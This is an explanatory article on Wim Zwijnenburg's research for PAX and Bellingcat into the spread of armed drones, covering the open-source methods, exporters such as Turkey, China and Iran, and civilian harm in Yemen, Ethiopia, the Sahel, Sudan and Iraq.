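# Wim Zwijnenburg's research for PAX on the spread of armed drones

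## Who is Wim Zwijnenburg, and how does he trace armed drones?

Wim Zwijnenburg is a Dutch researcher and campaigner who studies the spread of armed drones, which are weapon-carrying aircraft with no pilot on board that fly by remote control or on a programmed route. He leads the humanitarian disarmament work of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. Since the early 2010s he has written and co-written reports on which states and armed groups get armed drones, how they use them, and how governments might limit the trade. Most of his evidence comes from open-source research, which uses public material such as satellite images, photographs, videos, news reports and company brochures.

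He also contributes to Bellingcat, a collective of investigators who work from the same kind of material. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has published him on its blog, says he also works on the environmental damage of war. He has done field work in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, reported on how the fighting affected public health and the environment, and advocated at the UN Security Council and the UN Environment Assembly. In 2017 he received a UN Green Star Award for PAX's work in environmental emergencies.

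### PAX and its reports

PAX openly campaigns on armed drones as well as researching them. On its programme page, *Armed drones*, PAX says it has monitored the subject since 2012 and uses the results for "research-based advocacy". It holds meetings on drones alongside UN sessions on disarmament and human rights, and presses states to explain their legal grounds for using force with drones. From 2015 to 2021 it also coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society organisations that challenges the growing use of these weapons and takes its concerns to governments and European institutions. Zwijnenburg was the Forum's coordinator. The ICRC and the Dutch foreign-policy magazine Clingendael Spectator still give him that title in their biographies, though according to PAX's dates the role has ended.

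His writing on drones began before the monitoring did. Zwijnenburg and Oudes, in *Does unmanned make unacceptable?*, went through the military, ethical and legal arguments about drones and robots for IKV Pax Christi, the name under which PAX then worked, and they published a condensed version in a Dutch journal in 2011. In an article under his name alone, Zwijnenburg (2014), in *Drone-tocracy?*, wrote that the United States and its allies were losing their monopoly on the technology. The main reports followed:

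- August 2015: in PAX's *Unmanned & Uncontrolled* (2015) the organisation argued that arms export controls were failing to keep up with either military or civilian drones.
- July 2018: Zwijnenburg and Postma (2018), in *Unmanned Ambitions*, surveyed the newer producers and identified 21 states making over 60 types of small and medium-sized military drone.
- August 2020: Zwijnenburg and Jansen (2020), in *Violent Skies*, compared the wars in Yemen and eastern Ukraine and found at least 40 types of drone from 12 countries.
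- February 2021: Kurpershoek, Muñoz Valdez and Zwijnenburg (2021), in *Remote Horizons*, mapped drone operations in at least 20 states in North Africa, the Sahel and the Horn of Africa.
- October 2023: PAX's *Between terror strikes and targeted killings* (2023) is an overview of the drones that states and armed groups have used in Iraq.

The dates for 2018, 2020 and 2021 come from the title pages because the dates on PAX's website are unreliable. PAX's page for *Unmanned Ambitions* is dated 29 November 2020, and so is an older copy of its page for *Unmanned & Uncontrolled*. That date cannot be right for *Unmanned & Uncontrolled*, because Dutch ministers responded to the report in October 2016. (Their letter, in the Dutch lower house's file *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)* (Tweede Kamer, 2016), also mentions a companion study from February 2016, *Emerging Unmanned Threats*, on armed groups' use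 of commercial drones.) The July 2018 date on the title page of *Unmanned Ambitions* is also a few weeks too early, because Zwijnenburg and Postma mention an attempt on the Venezuelan president's life that August.

PAX describes Zwijnenburg as "author of the report" in its press statement for *Violent Skies*, which ReliefWeb carries. However, the title page lists Alies Jansen alongside him, and the drone researcher Dan Gettinger did additional research on both wars.

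The Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, paid for the reports of 2018, 2020 and 2021. PAX campaigns for tighter rules, so it has an interest in finding that the existing ones are too loose, which could affect how its reports interpret the drone counts. The counts are easier to check, since they rest on material that other people can also look at.

### What the reports count

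An armed drone can watch an area for hours, find targets for other weapons, and carry out strikes itself, though strikes may be the smaller part of its work. In Yemen, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) fought the Houthis, an armed movement that took the capital in 2014. Zwijnenburg and Jansen judged that crewed jets carried out most of the reported air attacks there. The coalition used its larger drones mainly to find and mark targets for those jets. A drone can therefore contribute to a death even when another aircraft drops the bomb.

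The PAX authors sort drones by the three classes of NATO, the Western military alliance:

| Class | Take-off weight | Typical endurance | Typical range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | under 150 kg | up to 3 hours | up to 80 km | Raven |
| II | 150 to 600 kg | about 10 hours | 100 to 200 km | Hermes 450 |
| III | over 600 kg | 24 hours or more | thousands of km for some, by satellite link | Reaper |

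The *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Primer* (2023) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that NATO classifies drones by weight. Zwijnenburg and Jansen mistakenly describe the 600 kilograms for Class III as the load a drone can carry, but in the NATO table they reprint, that figure is the dividing line between classes. Many Class III aircraft carry far less than 600 kilograms.

Class III includes medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, such as the Chinese Wing Loong II and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which stay up for about a day, may fire missiles, and return to a runway. A loitering munition also flies like a drone and can wait over an area, but it destroys itself when it hits its target. PAX's writers often call it a "suicide drone" or "kamikaze drone", whether it is a small battlefield weapon or a long-range one aimed at airports and oil plants. The third sort is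 the converted hobby drone, a cheap commercial product that an army or armed group adapts for military use. Islamic State first used such drones to film propaganda and scout enemy positions, later used them in attacks, and announced a separate drone unit at the beginning of 2017.

These differences determine what an outside researcher can see. A MALE drone needs a runway, and usually hangars and a control station, which can all appear in satellite images. A hobby drone fits in a rucksack, so researchers learn of it when its owners publish their footage, somebody films it, or it crashes.

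### Images, wrecks and trade fairs

For *Unmanned Ambitions*, Zwijnenburg and Postma used media reports, market studies, think-tank papers, manufacturers' specifications and visits to major arms fairs. The consultancy Armament Research Services provided technical content. As a sign of commercial interest, they also counted business events devoted to drones, which rose from 17 in 2013 to over 100 in 2017. These sources are better evidence of who wants to sell what than of which drones exist. The authors warn that manufacturers exhibit products still in development, a fair number of which may never reach an army.

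For *Violent Skies*, Zwijnenburg and Jansen gathered press reports and social media posts about every drone seen in Yemen since 2002 and in Ukraine since 2014, then entered each type in a database with its country of origin and its user. The list for Yemen has 22 entries, but two of them, both under Saudi Arabia, are marked "unconfirmed". Without those two, the Saudi-led coalition has ten types, the number they say they confirmed from visual evidence, so the headline total of 22 is slightly too high. The lists also include drones that had not been used in combat. One is the Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine had obtained in 2019 but, by their account, had not yet used in combat.

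The German, Austrian and South African drones are on the Yemeni list because their wreckage was found. Most reports of small and medium-sized drones crashing in Yemen date from 2015, and the authors infer that the coalition first used the drones it already had and bought larger ones later. That is plausible, but wrecks are a skewed sample because drones that always return to base leave none.

To show how often drones flew or attacked, Zwijnenburg and Jansen used figures from Osprey Flight Solutions, a company that monitors air strike incidents. Osprey counts "pings", each an event reported in the media, and it recorded 468 for eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2019. For Yemen and Saudi Arabia, the count rises steeply in 2018 and 2019. Zwijnenburg and Jansen note that nobody had verified these events, but they treat the rise as a clear sign of a trend. Some of it could come from journalists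 paying more attention to drones. The totals are even less reliable. The Saudi military claimed to have intercepted over 258 Houthi drones in about two years, whereas Osprey counted 160 Saudi interceptions since 2015, drones and missiles together. Zwijnenburg and Jansen give both figures in the same paragraph without reconciling them.

They concede that a database of public material reflects "only part of reality on the ground". Kurpershoek and colleagues also say their information on Africa is not comprehensive. They add that although there is evidence that African states own armed drones, it is unclear when and how anyone has used them. The gaps are unlikely to be random. Governments that keep their strikes secret, in places where few people can film or publish, will look more restrained in such a record than they are.

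### Two airfields and a war

Two Bellingcat investigations of the war in Ethiopia show most clearly how far images can support a claim. The war broke out in November 2020 between the federal government and the authorities of the northern region of Tigray. Within two weeks, a senior adviser to Tigray's president said that UAE drones were attacking from Assab, a port in neighbouring Eritrea where the Emirates had an air base.

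Bellingcat's *Are Emirati Armed Drones Supporting Ethiopia from an Eritrean Air Base?* (2020) first uses satellite pictures to show that drones were at the base, as the Tigrayan side had said. A picture from the company Planet Labs shows a drone with a wingspan of just over 20 metres, which matches the Wing Loong II, a type the UAE had acquired in 2017 and flown over Yemen. Older pictures show a probable Wing Loong I in 2015, two drone hangars in April 2018 and a third in November 2019. Three crates beside the hangars look like those at other bases that house large drones.

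The satellite picture confirmed only that the drones were at Assab, not that they had flown over Tigray. Ethiopia had fighter jets that could have carried out the strikes, and footage from around Tigray's capital indicated that jets were active there. The article described the rest of the claim as "possible, but improbable". The American broadcaster VOA, which credited the satellite analysis to Zwijnenburg, also reported that the drones' presence was confirmed but their use was not.

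The second case began with photographs that appeared online in early August 2021. They showed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, visiting an airport with army officers, with a drone control station and part of an aircraft in the background. Zwijnenburg's article for Bellingcat, *Is Ethiopia Flying Iranian-Made Armed Drones?* (2021), first matched the scenery to Semara, in the region next to Tigray. One photograph gave a glimpse of a screen inside the control station. The screen's layout and crosshair matched those in footage that Iranian television broadcast in 2019, and a search of footage from Chinese, Turkish and American drones found no other close match.

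A satellite picture taken the day before the photographs showed two aircraft, each six metres long with a 10-metre wingspan. That excluded the Wing Loong II, the TB2 and two other Chinese types, which all have longer wings. It left the Iranian Mohajer-6 and two models of similar size, one Turkish and one Chinese. Of these, the Mohajer-6 best fitted the outline in enhanced photographs. One of the two aircraft seemed to have a missile under it. Zwijnenburg called all this a "strong indication" and wrote that a conclusive statement would need better images. He also reported that Bellingcat could not verify another analyst's claim that debris from Tigray matched an Iranian missile. The defence publisher Janes agreed that the aircraft was too indistinct in the photograph to identify conclusively, though it too found the control station very similar to Iranian ones.

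A few months later PAX dropped this caution and wrote that Ethiopia "is flying" Mohajer-6 drones, citing the social media posts and satellite pictures. In the same post it reported a new armed drone in Ethiopia, the Wing Loong, and repeated that no proof had emerged of Emirati flights from Assab. PAX later covered the TB2 in *Turkish drones join Ethiopia's war, satellite imagery confirms*, where it again combined different kinds of evidence, including satellite pictures of an airbase and a video from an anonymous source. PAX could not verify the video's place or date.

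Later research supports the identification at Semara more than the conclusion about Assab. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Identifying the Drone-Launched Munitions Used in Ethiopian Air Strikes* lists the Mohajer-6 among the Ethiopian air force's three main armed drones, with the TB2 and the Wing Loong. On Assab, Zelalem (2025), in *Deadly skies*, dates the Ethiopian government's use of drones to November 2020, the month the Bellingcat article appeared. This suggests that "improbable" was too strong a word, though it doesn't show that Emirati aircraft flew over Tigray. The lack of public proof two weeks into the war was weak evidence either way.

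The presence of a drone at either airfield did not link it to a particular strike. Citizen Evidence Lab, a group that specialises in this kind of verification, looked for that link in munition remains. Each of the three drone types in Ethiopia fired only munitions from the country that made it, so a Turkish fragment at the site of a drone strike pointed to a TB2 and a Chinese one to a Wing Loong. The method works only as long as manufacturers don't make munitions that fit one another's drones.

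## Which countries supply armed drones, and did PAX foresee the market?

Turkey is now the main exporter of MALE drones, and China comes second. The United States and Israel still sell them too, while most of Iran's customers have bought loitering munitions. Zwijnenburg and Postma foresaw much of this in *Unmanned Ambitions* in 2018. They expected Turkey and Iran to win a larger share of the market within five to ten years, and both have. Their forecasts for the other newcomers were less accurate, and they tied Iran's growth as an exporter to the lifting of sanctions, which turned out not to be necessary.

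They asked how new producers would affect both the market, which the United States, Israel and China then dominated, and the rules that govern it.

### Counting drones and their owners

*Unmanned Ambitions* reports in its summary that over 90 states own military drones, that 24 of them have armed versions, and that armed drones are in use in 13 countries. A later chapter gives the number of countries that had used armed drones as 14. The 13 are places where armed drones were used and the 14 are states that used them, so the figures don't conflict. The United States is one user but accounts for at least three places, since the CIA carried out strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen.

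The figure of 24 is a loose count, because Zwijnenburg and Postma added to the 14 users another 10 countries whose companies or armed forces had acquired, displayed, developed or test-flown an armed drone. The "over 60 types" from 21 newer producers include unarmed military drones, such as the five small Indian models and all the Armenian ones.

They forecast a drone market worth US$21 billion, by 2021 in the summary and by 2025 in the chapter on future technology. Both passages rely on the same January 2018 press release, whose title covers 2017 to 2021, so 2021 is the right date. They note in their conclusion that civilian users made up the largest part of this market, so the figure is not the value of the military market alone.

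By March 2025, 48 states operated armed MALE drones, according to *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) by the British group Drone Wars UK. The group's November 2026 list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54 entries. Some of these are uncertain too: Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its six Chinese drones from service, and foreigners may be flying the ones in Libya and Somalia. The growth from 24 to 54 is therefore approximate, but no plausible correction would eliminate it. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, up from just over 40 in 2024. Ownership of MALE drones can't have nearly tripled in two years, so the Centre is probably counting smaller weapons as well.

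### The argument for mid-range drones

*Unmanned Ambitions* mainly argues that a buyer needs more than the aircraft. A top-end drone such as the American Reaper works through satellites, and the whole system takes a lot of money and skill to operate and maintain. Most of the new producers were building simpler drones that a crew could control by radio out to about 200 kilometres. That range is too short for a campaign on another continent, but it may be enough for a government fighting rebels at home.

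Zwijnenburg and Postma expected such drones to attract states that had small budgets, failed the leading exporters' conditions, or didn't want to depend on somebody else's satellites during a war. They thought the drones' weak points were their engines, their endurance and the weight of weapons they could carry.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes figures that allow a first test. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, compare the last two five-year periods:

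| Supplier | Share of world arms exports, 2016–20 | Share, 2021–25 | Change in volume | Largest customer, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5% | 5.6% | +11% | Pakistan (61%) |
| Turkey | 0.9% | 1.8% | +122% | Pakistan (16%) |
| Iran | 0.1% | 0.3% | +395% | Russia (73%) |

Turkey doubled its share, while Iran's grew from almost nothing but remained very small. These figures cover all major arms, including warships and air defence systems, so they don't measure how much of the growth came from drones.

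The other newcomers did worse. Zwijnenburg and Postma had listed Ukraine, Pakistan and South Africa, along with Turkey and Iran, as countries each pursuing part of the market. In the SIPRI data, South Africa's share of arms exports stayed at 0.4 per cent, Ukraine's fell from 1.0 to 0.3 per cent during the Russian invasion, and Pakistan is not among the 25 largest exporters. India ended its MALE drone project in January 2024, according to Drone Wars UK, and Taiwan's has had at least two crashes.

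The authors had also noticed growing ambition in Russia and the UAE. Russia's first apparent export of its Orion drone came to light only in January 2026, at an aviation show in Ethiopia. The UAE has become a supplier in Africa, according to an Africa Center for Strategic Studies study summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (2025).

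### China

Zwijnenburg and Postma treated China as a leader in drone technology that had yet to prove itself as an exporter. Chinese manufacturers charged less than their rivals and attached fewer conditions, which would help drones spread to smaller and poorer armed forces. But buyers might take the low price as a sign of poor quality, and Zwijnenburg and Postma wrote that Chinese competition had not yet hurt American or Israeli business.

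They underestimated how much progress China had already made. Their export figures, which put Israel first with about 165 drones and the United States second with 132, stop in 2014. Iraq and Saudi Arabia received their first armed Chinese drones in 2015, and Jordan acquired some in 2016. *Drone Transfers Data*, which the American think tank CSIS compiled from SIPRI's records, lists 181 Chinese drones that went to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, including 163 that could carry out strikes. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan bought about 70 per cent of the total.

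Price was not the only reason to buy from China. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are rich, and they turned to China after the United States declined to supply them, according to a Forbes analysis reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*. This fits the authors' point about states that other exporters turn away.

The report is less reliable on which countries bought which drones. It lists six reported buyers of the Wing Loong II: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. Some of them had probably bought the older Wing Loong I, the model Drone Wars UK records in Kazakhstan. Drone Wars UK also describes Nigeria, which announced the arrival of two Wing Loong IIs in November 2020, as the third country to operate that model, after China and the UAE.

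The doubts about quality were justified for the CH-4, another Chinese MALE drone. Jordan was unhappy with its six and put them up for sale. According to a 2019 American military report, Iraq appeared to have only one working CH-4. Algeria lost several, apparently during tests and training. But China has continued to find customers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received CH-4s in 2023, Algeria and Morocco have acquired Wing Loong IIs, and Iraq went on to buy the newer CH-5.

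A Saudi research centre signed a deal in 2017 for a factory to make CH-4 drones, which would also supply China's other customers in the Middle East. In its entry on Saudi Arabia, Drone Wars UK mentions no drones from such a factory, but it lists a more recent agreement to build the Akinci, a large Turkish drone, in the country.

### Turkey

Turkey built its own drones partly because it had trouble buying them. The United States agreed in 2008 to sell it ten Predators, then cancelled the sale in 2013, apparently over the disclosure of Israeli intelligence sources to Iran. Zwijnenburg and Postma write that the Turkish government wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers and become a leading producer itself.

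The first customer was the Turkish military. It used the Bayraktar TB2 against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group in south-eastern Turkey and northern Iraq, and against Kurdish forces in northern Syria. According to a press report the authors cite, armed drones helped to kill, wound or capture about 600 PKK fighters from September 2016 onwards. The failed coup of 2016 also made drones more attractive because it left the air force short of pilots. By June 2017, it had one pilot for every two F-16 fighter jets.

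The authors pointed out in their 2018 report that use in combat would help the newer producers sell their drones. Qatar became the TB2's first foreign buyer that year, according to AZERTAC's *Bayraktar TB2*. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them against Armenian forces that autumn.

By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). The think tank credits short delivery times and the good press that the TB2 earned in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 bought TB2s. From 2018 to September 2023, Turkey, China and the United States together made 69 sales of armed drones, of which Turkey made 65 per cent, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. This comparison excludes Iran and Israel.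 Zwijnenburg and Postma had allowed five to ten years for the shift in the market, which took about three.

Turkey has kept its lead. Baykar (2026), which makes the TB2, reports contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akinci, and exports worth US$2.2 billion in 2025. These are the company's own figures, and some of the contracts may not have led to deliveries. Drone Wars UK lists TB2s in 28 countries outside Turkey, including Libya and Somalia. Recent recipients include Kenya in 2024, and Kuwait and Croatia in 2025. The group also counts 24 countries that have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

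This is partly the market of poorer buyers that the report described. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Togo all own TB2s and probably could not run a fleet of Reapers. But Poland, Romania, Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE own TB2s too. The TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024), and that appeals to rich states as well. Sezer and Gumrukcu (2026), in *Analysis-Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift*, add that many buyers find Turkish weapons quicker to get and easier to adapt.

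The technical side of the argument is also out of date, because some of the poorer customers soon wanted more than a simple drone with a radio link. Burkina Faso and Mali bought Akincis after their TB2s, and Chad's Turkish Anka drones appear to have satellite antennas, which would let crews in the capital fly them in the far north of the country.

The older suppliers have kept the expensive end of the market. Belgium has received American SkyGuardians, and Canada and Denmark have ordered them, while Germany chose the Israeli Heron TP. Canada's contract for 11 SkyGuardians is worth US$1.8 billion, while Croatia is paying about US$95 million for six TB2s. Both prices include weapons and support, and the packages differ, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

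### Iran

Iran developed its first drones during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. When the war ended, it could no longer buy weapons from its traditional allies, so it built up its own industry. The government kept investing in drones despite sanctions. Zwijnenburg and Postma report that Iran captured an American Sentinel drone in 2011 and a ScanEagle in 2013 and used them to develop its own. They thought the Shahed-129, Iran's first armed MALE drone, was probably a copy of the Predator. Venezuela was an early customer and reportedly received 12 Mohajer-2 drones in 2008.

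The authors wrote that if sanctions ended, Iran's drone programmes would probably develop further, and that Iran might become a more significant supplier if it had the political will to export. But the United States was reimposing its sanctions when the report came out. A UN ban on Iranian arms exports lapsed in October 2020, while American and European sanctions stayed. Iran's arms exports still grew almost fivefold between the two periods that George and colleagues compare. Russia took 73 per cent of them, Venezuela 17 per cent and the Houthis 9 per cent.

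The forecast did not consider that a large customer might itself be under sanctions. Russia became one after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and sanctions then gave it no reason to avoid Iranian weapons. Most of the drones Iran sent were loitering munitions, which Drone Wars UK calls one-way attack drones and excludes from its count. The group also cites a Guardian report of six Mohajer-6s and 12 larger Shahed drones that can fire weapons and return.

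Iran has found far fewer export customers for its MALE drones than Turkey has. Oryx (2021), a website that tracks military equipment, lists two confirmed customers for Iran's Mohajer-6 and 31 for Turkey's TB2. Iran's Shahed and Ababil loitering munitions have spread more widely. CNAS lists Russia and Tajikistan among the recipients, as well as the armed groups Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

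The designs have spread along with the weapons. Russia now makes the Geran-2, its own version of Iran's Shahed-136, and the Houthis build drones from Iranian designs. Zwijnenburg and Postma had described Iran as copying American drones, but according to the Wikipedia article *Drone warfare*, the LUCAS, a loitering munition that the American military presented in July 2025, uses technology reverse-engineered from the Shahed-136.

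### The "AK-47" of drones

Zwijnenburg and Postma worried about cheap drones and asked, "who will develop the AK-47 version of the drone?" They meant a drone that, like the Soviet rifle, is cheap and easy to make and operate, so that all sorts of states and armed groups can use it.

The Shahed-136 comes closer to fitting than the TB2, the obvious candidate among the drones they profiled. The Shahed has gone to governments and armed groups, several countries make versions of it, and the American one costs about US$35,000. At Croatia's price, six TB2s cost as much as a small air force can spend in years, and they need trained crews and an airfield.

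Skydagger, a Turkish company, has exported its small one-way attack drones to more than 30 countries, according to Yıldırım's (2026) report for Turkey's state news agency, *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı*. In November 2026 it showed them at an arms fair in Mali. A count of MALE drones leaves out such sales, so the 54 states on Drone Wars UK's list are only part of the market.

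PAX foresaw some of this. It devoted a section to loitering munitions and argued that export rules should treat them as drones. Some experts objected that a weapon that doesn't return isn't a drone, but PAX replied that a loitering munition does everything a drone does except land. Demand picked up two years later. CNAS dates the surge of international interest to Azerbaijan's successful use of these weapons in 2020.

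*Unmanned Ambitions* also separates automation from autonomy. In an automated drone, a person decides on the course of action and supervises it throughout. Autonomy comes in degrees, from a system that follows its own rules under human oversight to one that decides without any human involvement. The 2018 paper says that fully autonomous drones, able to decide and act alone in a complex environment, were not yet in operation. One of its examples, an Israeli loitering munition called the Harpy, comes close to this, as the paper describes it as having a self-navigating system for targeting enemy radars. SIPRI (2026) now counts autonomous weapon systems and drone swarms among the weapons in routine use in armed conflicts. The 2018 description is therefore out of date, although "autonomous" can include weapons under human supervision, so routine use of such systems doesn't mean that drones choosing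 their targets without any human involvement are equally common.

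## What happens to civilians and regional security when armed drones arrive?

Armed drones killed more civilians in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026 than everything else in the war combined, according to the UN. They have killed hundreds more civilians in Ethiopia and the Sahel. They have also let armed groups hit oil plants, airports and power stations that used to be out of reach. It is less clear that drones make wars spread, and PAX's case studies can't show whether jets or artillery would have killed fewer people.

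PAX broadly argues that drones make governments resort to force more easily, because they are cheap and put no pilot at risk. It also argues that strikes across a border can provoke retaliation, and that unexplained killings set a precedent for other states. Armed groups get drones too and use them against targets far from the front. Survivors rarely learn who attacked them or why, and rarely get compensation. Zwijnenburg and his co-authors built this argument mainly through studies of particular wars.

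### Yemen and eastern Ukraine

In November 2002 a CIA drone fired a missile at a car in Yemen carrying six suspected al-Qaeda members. Zwijnenburg and Jansen call this the first drone strike outside a recognised armed conflict, and in *Violent Skies* they trace drone use in Yemen from then to early 2020. They list 22 types of drone, which came from nine countries and had at least six users.

Zwijnenburg and Jansen take their figures for civilian deaths from two outside counts, both of American strikes only. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 329 strikes and between 174 and 225 civilian deaths up to August 2019. New America Foundation, a think tank, counted about 280 strikes and between 115 and 149 civilian deaths. Zwijnenburg and Jansen attribute the difference in strike numbers to method. That difference explains only part of the gap in deaths, because the Bureau's figures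 work out at 53 to 68 civilian deaths per 100 strikes and New America's at 41 to 53. The two organisations probably also disagree about how many people died in particular strikes, or which of the dead were civilians.

The American government's figure is much lower. PKSOI (2020), a US Army institute for peacekeeping, cites a July 2016 White House statement that American strikes, by drones and other aircraft, had killed up to 116 civilians in Pakistan, Yemen and Africa since 2009. New America's minimum count for Yemen alone is about the same, but it covers more years.

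Zwijnenburg and Jansen report that the UAE used its Wing Loong II drones for targeted killings of Houthi leaders, but they give no death toll for the Saudi-led coalition's drones. Jets carried out most of the coalition's air attacks, so the civilian toll of its air war can't be evidence about armed drones in particular.

The Houthis' own drones changed faster than anyone else's. In 2015 they used a hobby drone to gather intelligence. They then used the Qasef-1, a copy of an Iranian loitering munition with a range of 100 to 150 kilometres, and later weapons that could fly 1,500 kilometres, deep into Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Houthis attacked military bases, commanders, airports, oil refineries and water infrastructure. Saudi air defences stopped most of these drones, and the physical damage was limited. The Houthis also claimed the most famous attack, on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq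 and Khurais in September 2019, but Zwijnenburg and Jansen attribute it to Iran.

Before the Russian invasion of 2022, eastern Ukraine had about as many types of drone, 23 from eight countries, but both sides used them mostly to find targets for other weapons. The Russian-backed separatists did attack with hobby drones, up to three times a day according to a Ukrainian army spokesperson. Russian specialists also traced drone signals back to the operators, and some Ukrainian soldiers died in the strikes that followed. Fighters in the two wars had nearly the same number of drone types but used them very differently, so the number of types is a poor guide to the harm drones cause.

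### Africa

In *Remote Horizons*, Kurpershoek and colleagues mapped 20 or more states and found armed drones in use in at least nine. Libya had the most intensive drone war. Forces on General Khalifa Haftar's side carried out some 850 drone strikes within a year, while their opponents carried out 250 air strikes, an unknown number of them with drones. The Libyans probably could not fly the larger drones without foreign help, and at times a Libyan side claimed an attack that a foreign state had carried out. Drones also hit hospitals and ambulances, and nobody took responsibility.

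Kurpershoek and colleagues mainly criticise the secrecy around drone strikes. Governments that used armed drones in Africa did not systematically publish their legal grounds, the number and identity of the dead, or the results of any investigation. In Niger, it was hard even to establish whether strikes had happened. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said in 2018 that American drones had killed civilians there. Kurpershoek and colleagues first call this accusation difficult to verify, then write that no drone strikes had been reported in Niger, and suggest that the Commission may also have meant strikes elsewhere in the region.

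Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* (2025) counts at least 943 civilians killed in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, in Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. Ethiopian drones killed 490 of them, or 52 per cent. *Remote Horizons* did not establish whether Nigeria's drones had hurt any civilians, but in December 2023 two misdirected Nigerian drone strikes killed at least 85 people at a religious festival in the village of Tudun Biri.

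To compile the list, Drone Wars UK searched ACLED, a database of conflict events, for drone strikes with civilian casualties, then looked for other reports of each strike. It left out incidents that remained ambiguous, so 943 is a cautious minimum. But the search excluded strikes that harmed no civilians, so the average of about 19 deaths per incident doesn't apply to drone strikes in general.

The evidence for individual entries varies. After a strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, in Tigray, Human Rights Watch identified fragments of a Turkish munition that TB2s usually carry. For a strike on a nursery school in the Tigrayan capital, Drone Wars UK cites Zwijnenburg, who had spotted TB2s at an Ethiopian airport in a satellite picture from the day before. As at Assab and Semara, this shows that the drones were in the country, but not that they were over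 the school. Zwijnenburg also spoke at the launch webinar for *Death on Delivery*, so the study is not an entirely independent check on PAX.

Sudan accounts for only four of the incidents, with 91 deaths. Drones have since killed far more civilians in its civil war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The UN Human Rights Office confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, of which drones caused over 1,630, or 73 per cent, according to its press release in allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). This ten-month drone toll in one country is well over Drone Wars UK's total for six countries in three years. Both are minimum counts, and the gap is too large to be explained by their different methods.

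Drones' share of confirmed deaths fell from over 80 per cent in the first half of the year to about 62 per cent in the next four months. Many of the later deaths came in October, when drone strikes by both sides killed at least 306 people in three weeks, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026). In the first half of the year, the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 20 on civilian vehicles and 16 on health facilities.

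*Remote Horizons* has one short paragraph on Sudan, about an alleged Israeli strike and some Iranian surveillance drones. The war there began two years after the report's publication and could hardly have been foreseen. The report was right about the direction in which the continent was heading, but nothing in its survey indicated that Sudan would fare worst.

### Iraq

Nearly every kind of drone user has operated in Iraq at the same time. In 2023 PAX set out to cover all of them, and found that drone use there had gone from gathering intelligence to targeted killings and proxy warfare. Islamic State invested millions in its drone programme. Other armed groups and state forces soon copied it, including Iran-linked militias that are part of Iraq's security apparatus. PAX writes that attackers tried and failed to kill Iraq's president with a drone in 2021, but the target was the prime minister,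 Mustafa al-Kadhimi.

PAX says Turkey is the main user of armed drones for extrajudicial killings in Iraq. It counts dozens of Turkish strikes in or near populated areas, aimed at suspected militants in cars, houses and even medical facilities. PAX says these strikes often killed civilians.

It is hard to say how many civilians the strikes have killed in northern Iraq. Neither activists nor officials could give a death toll when the news agency AFP asked them in 2020, according to its story in Arab News, *Turkey, Iran deploy drones in north Iraq against Kurd rebels*. Zwijnenburg told AFP that few people or journalists were on the ground where many of the strikes took place. A death toll would also leave out displacement. Activists said frightened residents had abandoned dozens of border villages, and the mayor of Sinjar said Turkish bombing kept displaced Yazidis, a religious minority, from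 going home, according to the same AFP story in Space War, *Turkey Iran deploy game changing drones in north Iraq*.

Nonviolent Peaceforce (2026), an organisation that protects civilians in conflicts, considers Iraq a special case. It argues that drones put Iraqis at greater risk because the country's armed groups are varied and live among the population. If so, PAX's findings on Iraq may not apply to countries where two armies fight along a single front line.

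### Would other weapons have killed fewer people?

In a report co-written with Zwijnenburg, Kurpershoek and colleagues grant that a drone strike can be more precise than an attack with unguided bombs. But precision only helps if the attackers know whom they are targeting. The report points to "signature strikes", in which attackers choose people by characteristics such as age, sex and whether they carry a weapon. It also warns that errors become more likely when analysts in several agencies and countries handle the same intelligence. Cora Morris, who co-wrote *Death on Delivery*, told Swissinfo that some governments seem to define a target so broadly that whole areas become liable to attack.

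Testing whether drones spare civilians would require comparing civilian deaths per strike for drones and other aircraft in the same war and under the same rules. *Remote Horizons* describes a nearly suitable case in Libya, where the United States reported 495 air strikes by the end of 2016, 60 per cent of them by Reaper drones. Drones and crewed aircraft were fighting the same enemy under one command, but the report doesn't compare the civilian deaths from their strikes. *Death on Delivery* couldn't make the comparison because it lists only drone strikes.

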